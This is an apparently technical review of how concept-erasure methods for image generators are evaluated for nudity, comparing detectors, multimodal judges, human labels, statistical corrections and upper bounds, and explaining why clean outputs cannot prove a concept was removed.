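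But using the same detector doesn't make results comparable if papers use different thresholds, body-part labels, prompts and implementations, as the conflicting results for UCE and SAFREE showed. A reader can compare TEA with DES on FLUX mainly because one team tested both. NudeNet also misses obvious nudity, as Liu and colleagues found in their manual review. NudeNet rates are worth reporting for continuity, along with the settings used, but a low rate alone can't support a claim that a model rarely produces nudity.

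### A multimodal judge with NudeNet beside it

*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* proposes a method called PAIR and uses ImageGuard, a multimodal language model specialised in judging unsafe images, as its main evaluator. The paper argues that ImageGuard can interpret context, whereas traditional detectors often misclassify synthetic images. It also reports NudeNet's rates, using a threshold of 0.7 and four labels. The table gives the percentage of images that each evaluator flagged on prompts from I2P.

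| Model | ImageGuard | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original SD v1.4 | 51.0 | 29.7 |
| PAIR | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| RECE | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| ESD | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| AGE | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Co-Erasing | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| SPM | 25.0 | 14.0 |

Publishing both the ImageGuard and NudeNet results lets readers see that PAIR ranks first and SPM last under either evaluator, while RECE drops from second under ImageGuard to fifth under NudeNet.

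ImageGuard flags more images than NudeNet for every model here, whereas LlavaGuard flagged fewer than NudeNet on FLUX. Replacing NudeNet with a multimodal judge can therefore raise or lower the reported rate, so multimodal judges are not a single standard. These results don't show that ImageGuard is stricter than LlavaGuard, because the generators, prompts and NudeNet settings differ.

The PAIR team also used ImageGuard to select training images, keeping only those it flagged for nudity. As with VisualErase and NudeNet, the training may therefore have left out the same kinds of nudity that the evaluator misses. PAIR's first place under NudeNet is somewhat reassuring, since the team didn't use NudeNet to select the training images. However, the percentages fit 300 images per model, and in that case NudeNet flagged only four images from PAIR and nine from ESD.

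PAIR's lead over RECE is better supported, at least under ImageGuard. Over three random seeds, ImageGuard flagged an average of 2.56% of PAIR's images and 6.33% of RECE's (p < 0.001), so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. But the significance test is based on ImageGuard's verdicts, so it can't detect a bias in ImageGuard that favours one method.

Whether PAIR is safer than RECE depends on the prompts, so a test on one set doesn't show which is safer on another. PAIR's attack success rate is much lower than RECE's on MMA (7.5% against 40.6%), but higher on UnlearnDiff (7.4% against 3.2%) and Ring-A-Bell (20.0% against 8.4%).

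Participants in the PAIR paper's human study also preferred PAIR, but their choices don't measure safety alone. The 50 participants compared images from four methods and chose the one that best removed nudity while keeping the rest of the scene. They chose PAIR 49.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking judged the same 50 cases by similar criteria and chose PAIR 74.0% of the time.

### Graded labels

Graded labels can distinguish a safe image from a failed one, which a binary detector cannot do. Kil and colleagues argue that binary detectors give a good score to a model whose images collapse into noise, because noise contains no nudity to detect. Their rubric labels such images "not relevant", which keeps them out of the safety rate, the share of images labelled safe or partial.

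The table shows how much the choice of measure changes the results on 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. Both evaluators scored the same images, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | NudeNet flags | Full nudity | Not relevant | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 8.9 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 54.4 |
| SAFREE | 8.9 | 11.4 | 5.1 | 83.5 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 84.8 |
| EBSG | 11.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 96.2 |

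SAFREE with SGF has the fewest NudeNet flags, RECE has the least full nudity, and EBSG, the team's own method, has the highest safety rate. RECE and SAFREE are tied under NudeNet, but nearly half of RECE's images contain no person.

EBSG's large lead over RECE comes from generating people more often, not from producing less nudity. The judge found full nudity in two of EBSG's images and none of RECE's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the P4D prompts, RECE again produces slightly less full nudity (1.3% against 2.6%) but has a much lower safety rate (70.2% against 97.4%).

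A safety claim should rest on the rate of full nudity, plus partial nudity if the developer's policy forbids it. The "not relevant" rate should be reported beside it as a measure of retention. A "not relevant" image, such as an empty room generated for a portrait prompt, fails the request but doesn't expose anyone to nudity. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has collapsed. Kil and colleagues inspected every "not relevant" image from a further set of tests and found them all coherent and recognisable.

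That second number is still important for understanding how a method works. Farashah and colleagues found that some methods erased celebrities partly by drawing no face, which a celebrity detector would count as success.

The labels are only as accurate as the judge, though. Kil and colleagues' judge assigned "full" much more often than people did, so its rates need correcting before anyone uses them to estimate how much nudity a model produces.

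### Requiring signals to agree

With two evaluators, a researcher can count a failure only when both flag an image (an "all" rule) or when either does (an "any" rule). If their errors are independent, the accuracy of the combined rule follows from the sensitivities se₁ and se₂ and the specificities sp₁ and sp₂:

- All: sensitivity = se₁ × se₂, and specificity = 1 − (1 − sp₁)(1 − sp₂)
- Any: sensitivity = 1 − (1 − se₁)(1 − se₂), and specificity = sp₁ × sp₂

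Suppose both evaluators have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of the images really show nudity.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 90% | 90% | 11.6% |
| All | 81% | 99% | 2.6% |
| Any | 99% | 81% | 20.6% |

The "all" rule comes closest to the true rate of 2%, but it misses 19% of the nude images. The "any" rule misses only 1%, but most of the images it flags are clean.

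Real evaluators' errors are rarely independent, since the same blurred or half-hidden body can cause errors in both. This reduces the benefit of combining them, and two evaluators that always made the same mistakes would be no better than one. However much their errors overlap, requiring agreement can never catch more nudity than the better evaluator alone, because each evaluator must flag an image for the "all" rule to flag it.

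The combined rule of Xiang and colleagues requires both of LlavaGuard's answers but accepts either of two further signals. The team set it to avoid false alarms, which makes sense when false alarms are distorting a comparison. It is less suitable for showing that a model is safe, because any nudity the rule misses also lowers the reported rate.

The original model's results leave unclear how many explicit images the combined rule misses. On ordinary nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 94.1% of the model's images and the combined rule flagged 35.6%, consistent with 111 and 42 of 118 images. If the rule catches 78.9% of explicit images, as it did on the team's labelled sample, about 53 of the 118 were explicit. NudeNet would then have flagged at least 58 of the 65 images that were not explicit.

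This is possible, given Xiang and colleagues' strict definition of nudity. The rule could also be missing more nudity than the sample suggests. Labelling those 118 images by hand would help settle this, and would probably provide more than the 19 explicit examples in the original sample.

An "any" rule is most useful for choosing which images people should check. It produces too many false alarms for its rate to be the one reported, but reviewers can reject the false alarms, and the rule leaves less nudity among the images they don't see.

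### Correcting a rate with human labels

A small sample with human labels can turn a flag rate into an estimate of the true rate. If q is the observed flag rate, solving the observed-rate formula for the true rate p gives

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

In Kil and colleagues' human study, the judge flagged 85 of the 328 images as full violations (25.9%) and the volunteers 34 (10.4%). The judge's sensitivity was 94.1%, and it correctly passed 241 of the other 294 images, a specificity of 82.0%. The correction gives

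p = (0.259 + 0.820 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.820 − 1) = 10.4%

The corrected rate matches the volunteers' rate exactly, but only because the correction uses error rates from the same 328 images. The match checks the arithmetic but doesn't show that the correction works on new images.

Applying these pooled error rates to a single category and method can produce impossible estimates. The judge labeled 2.5% of EBSG's images on Ring-A-Bell as full nudity, and the formula then gives an estimated true rate of −20%.

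A shared correction also can't fix a ranking, because equal error rates leave the order unchanged. Only separate error rates can reverse it.

Suppose an evaluator flags 6% of method A's images and 5% of method B's, and has 90% sensitivity on both. If its specificity is 96% on A's images and 99% on B's, the corrected rates are 2.3% for A and 4.5% for B, so A is safer. Using the average specificity of 97.5% for both would instead give 4.0% and 2.9%, and B would still appear safer. Fiedler's study of language models showed that this can happen in practice, since correcting two models with error rates from only one of them made the comparison worse.

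Corrected rates are also less certain than they look, because the error rates are estimates too. For N unlabelled images, with specificity measured on n₀ clean images and sensitivity on n₁ images that show the concept, the standard error is approximately

√( q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/n₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/n₁ ) / (se + sp − 1)

Suppose an evaluator flags 5% of 1,000 images, with a specificity of 97% measured on 200 clean images and a sensitivity of 90% measured on 50 nude ones. The corrected rate is 2.3%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Labelling four times as many clean images would reduce the standard error to about 1.0 points. Generating four times as many unlabelled images would reduce it only to 1.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

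When few images are flagged, people can check all of them and a random sample of the rest. Suppose an evaluator flags 50 of 1,000 images and people confirm nudity in 20, or 2.0% of the total. They then check 300 of the 950 unflagged images and find none. With 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the unflagged images contain nudity, so the rate for the whole batch is at most about 2.9%. This takes 350 labels and doesn't require estimating the evaluator's sensitivity on another set of images.

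Checking the flagged images would take little time for the best methods. If the PAIR paper's percentages come from 300 images per model, ImageGuard flagged eight of PAIR's images and 19 of RECE's. Checking those 27 images would show whether false alarms explain PAIR's lead, although it wouldn't reveal nudity that ImageGuard missed.

### What zero failures prove

Finding no failures in a sample doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a model produces the concept with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

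upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Xiang and colleagues' combined rule found no failures in 118 cases for VisualErase under the UDA attack, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 2.5%. This bound assumes that the rule catches every failure, but it caught only 15 of 19 explicit images (78.9%) in the labelled sample. Dividing by that sensitivity raises the bound to about 3.2%.

That sensitivity was estimated from only 19 images. The lower end of its 95% interval is about 57%, which would give a bound of 4.4%. A developer with a limit of 5% could still accept the result, but one with a limit of 3% couldn't.

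Sample size can matter more than whether the count is exactly zero. On the MMA prompts, the rule flagged one VisualErase image out of about 1,000, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5%, or 0.6% after allowing for a sensitivity of 78.9%. That is stronger evidence of a low rate than no failures in 118 images. To show that a rate is below 1% when no failures are found, a researcher needs 299 images with a perfect evaluator and 378 with one that catches 78.9% of failures.

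By the same calculation, the combined rule's false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%, even though it raised no false alarms on the 64 clean images in the labelled sample. This uncertainty matters when comparing the safety of a method that has no flagged images with one that has a few. It doesn't weaken the bound on the method with none, since false alarms could only have added flags.

Zero failures are weak evidence that one method is safer than another. Under UDA, VisualErase, SalUn and STEREO had no flagged cases, and AdvUnlearn had one. AdvUnlearn's rate of 0.7% is well below the upper bound on VisualErase's rate, so the data don't show which of the four methods is safest under that attack.

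All these bounds depend on the tested prompts being a random sample of the prompts that matter. They don't cover a different attack, however many images the researcher generates with the first one.

### Why agreement can't show removal

If NudeNet, a multimodal judge and a panel of people all agree that no image from an erased model shows nudity, that is good evidence about those images. But Shi and colleagues showed with recovery tests that a model can pass such an inspection and still be able to generate the erased concept.

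*When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., NeurIPS 2025) distinguishes between avoiding a concept in the output and removing the model's knowledge of it. A model that only avoids the concept can have the same flag rate as one that has lost it.

This distinction is unusually clear for some methods. EBSG, for example, steers generation without changing any of the model's weights, so the original model would remain intact even if every evaluator gave a flag rate of 0%. Kil and colleagues describe their robustness tests as evidence of suppression while EBSG is active, not of permanent removal.

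TEA changes the text encoder but not the network that generates the image. It can make that network much less likely to receive a representation that leads to nudity, which may be enough for a company running the model. But a low flag rate can't show that the network itself has lost the ability to generate nudity. Farashah and colleagues also leave open whether further training could bring the concept back.

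Results for methods that do change the image network can be misleading too. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift, the celebrity detector found her in none of the images from ordinary prompts or from six attacks. A seventh attack, TINA+, had a success rate of 94%. Xiang and colleagues used the same detector throughout, so the change of attack revealed the problem, and a better detector wouldn't have revealed it in the first seven sets of results.

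VisualErase did much better under TINA+, with a rate of 6% for Taylor Swift and 0% for both Van Gogh's style and, under the combined rule, nudity. Xiang and colleagues interpret their results as more complete erasure of the model's visual ability. The results support the claim that VisualErase resists this attack better than STEREO does, and the team didn't train on the attack's outputs. But they don't establish that the concepts were removed, because an eighth test could still recover them, as the seventh did with STEREO.

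No number of clean images can prove that a concept has been removed, because a single recognisable image of it would disprove the claim. Tests of a model's internal workings can strengthen the case for removal, especially when people outside the original team choose them, but they too cover only the possibilities someone thought to examine. A developer can usually support only a narrower claim that specifies the tests, who ran them, what access they had to the model, and the highest rate of recognisable images consistent with the results.
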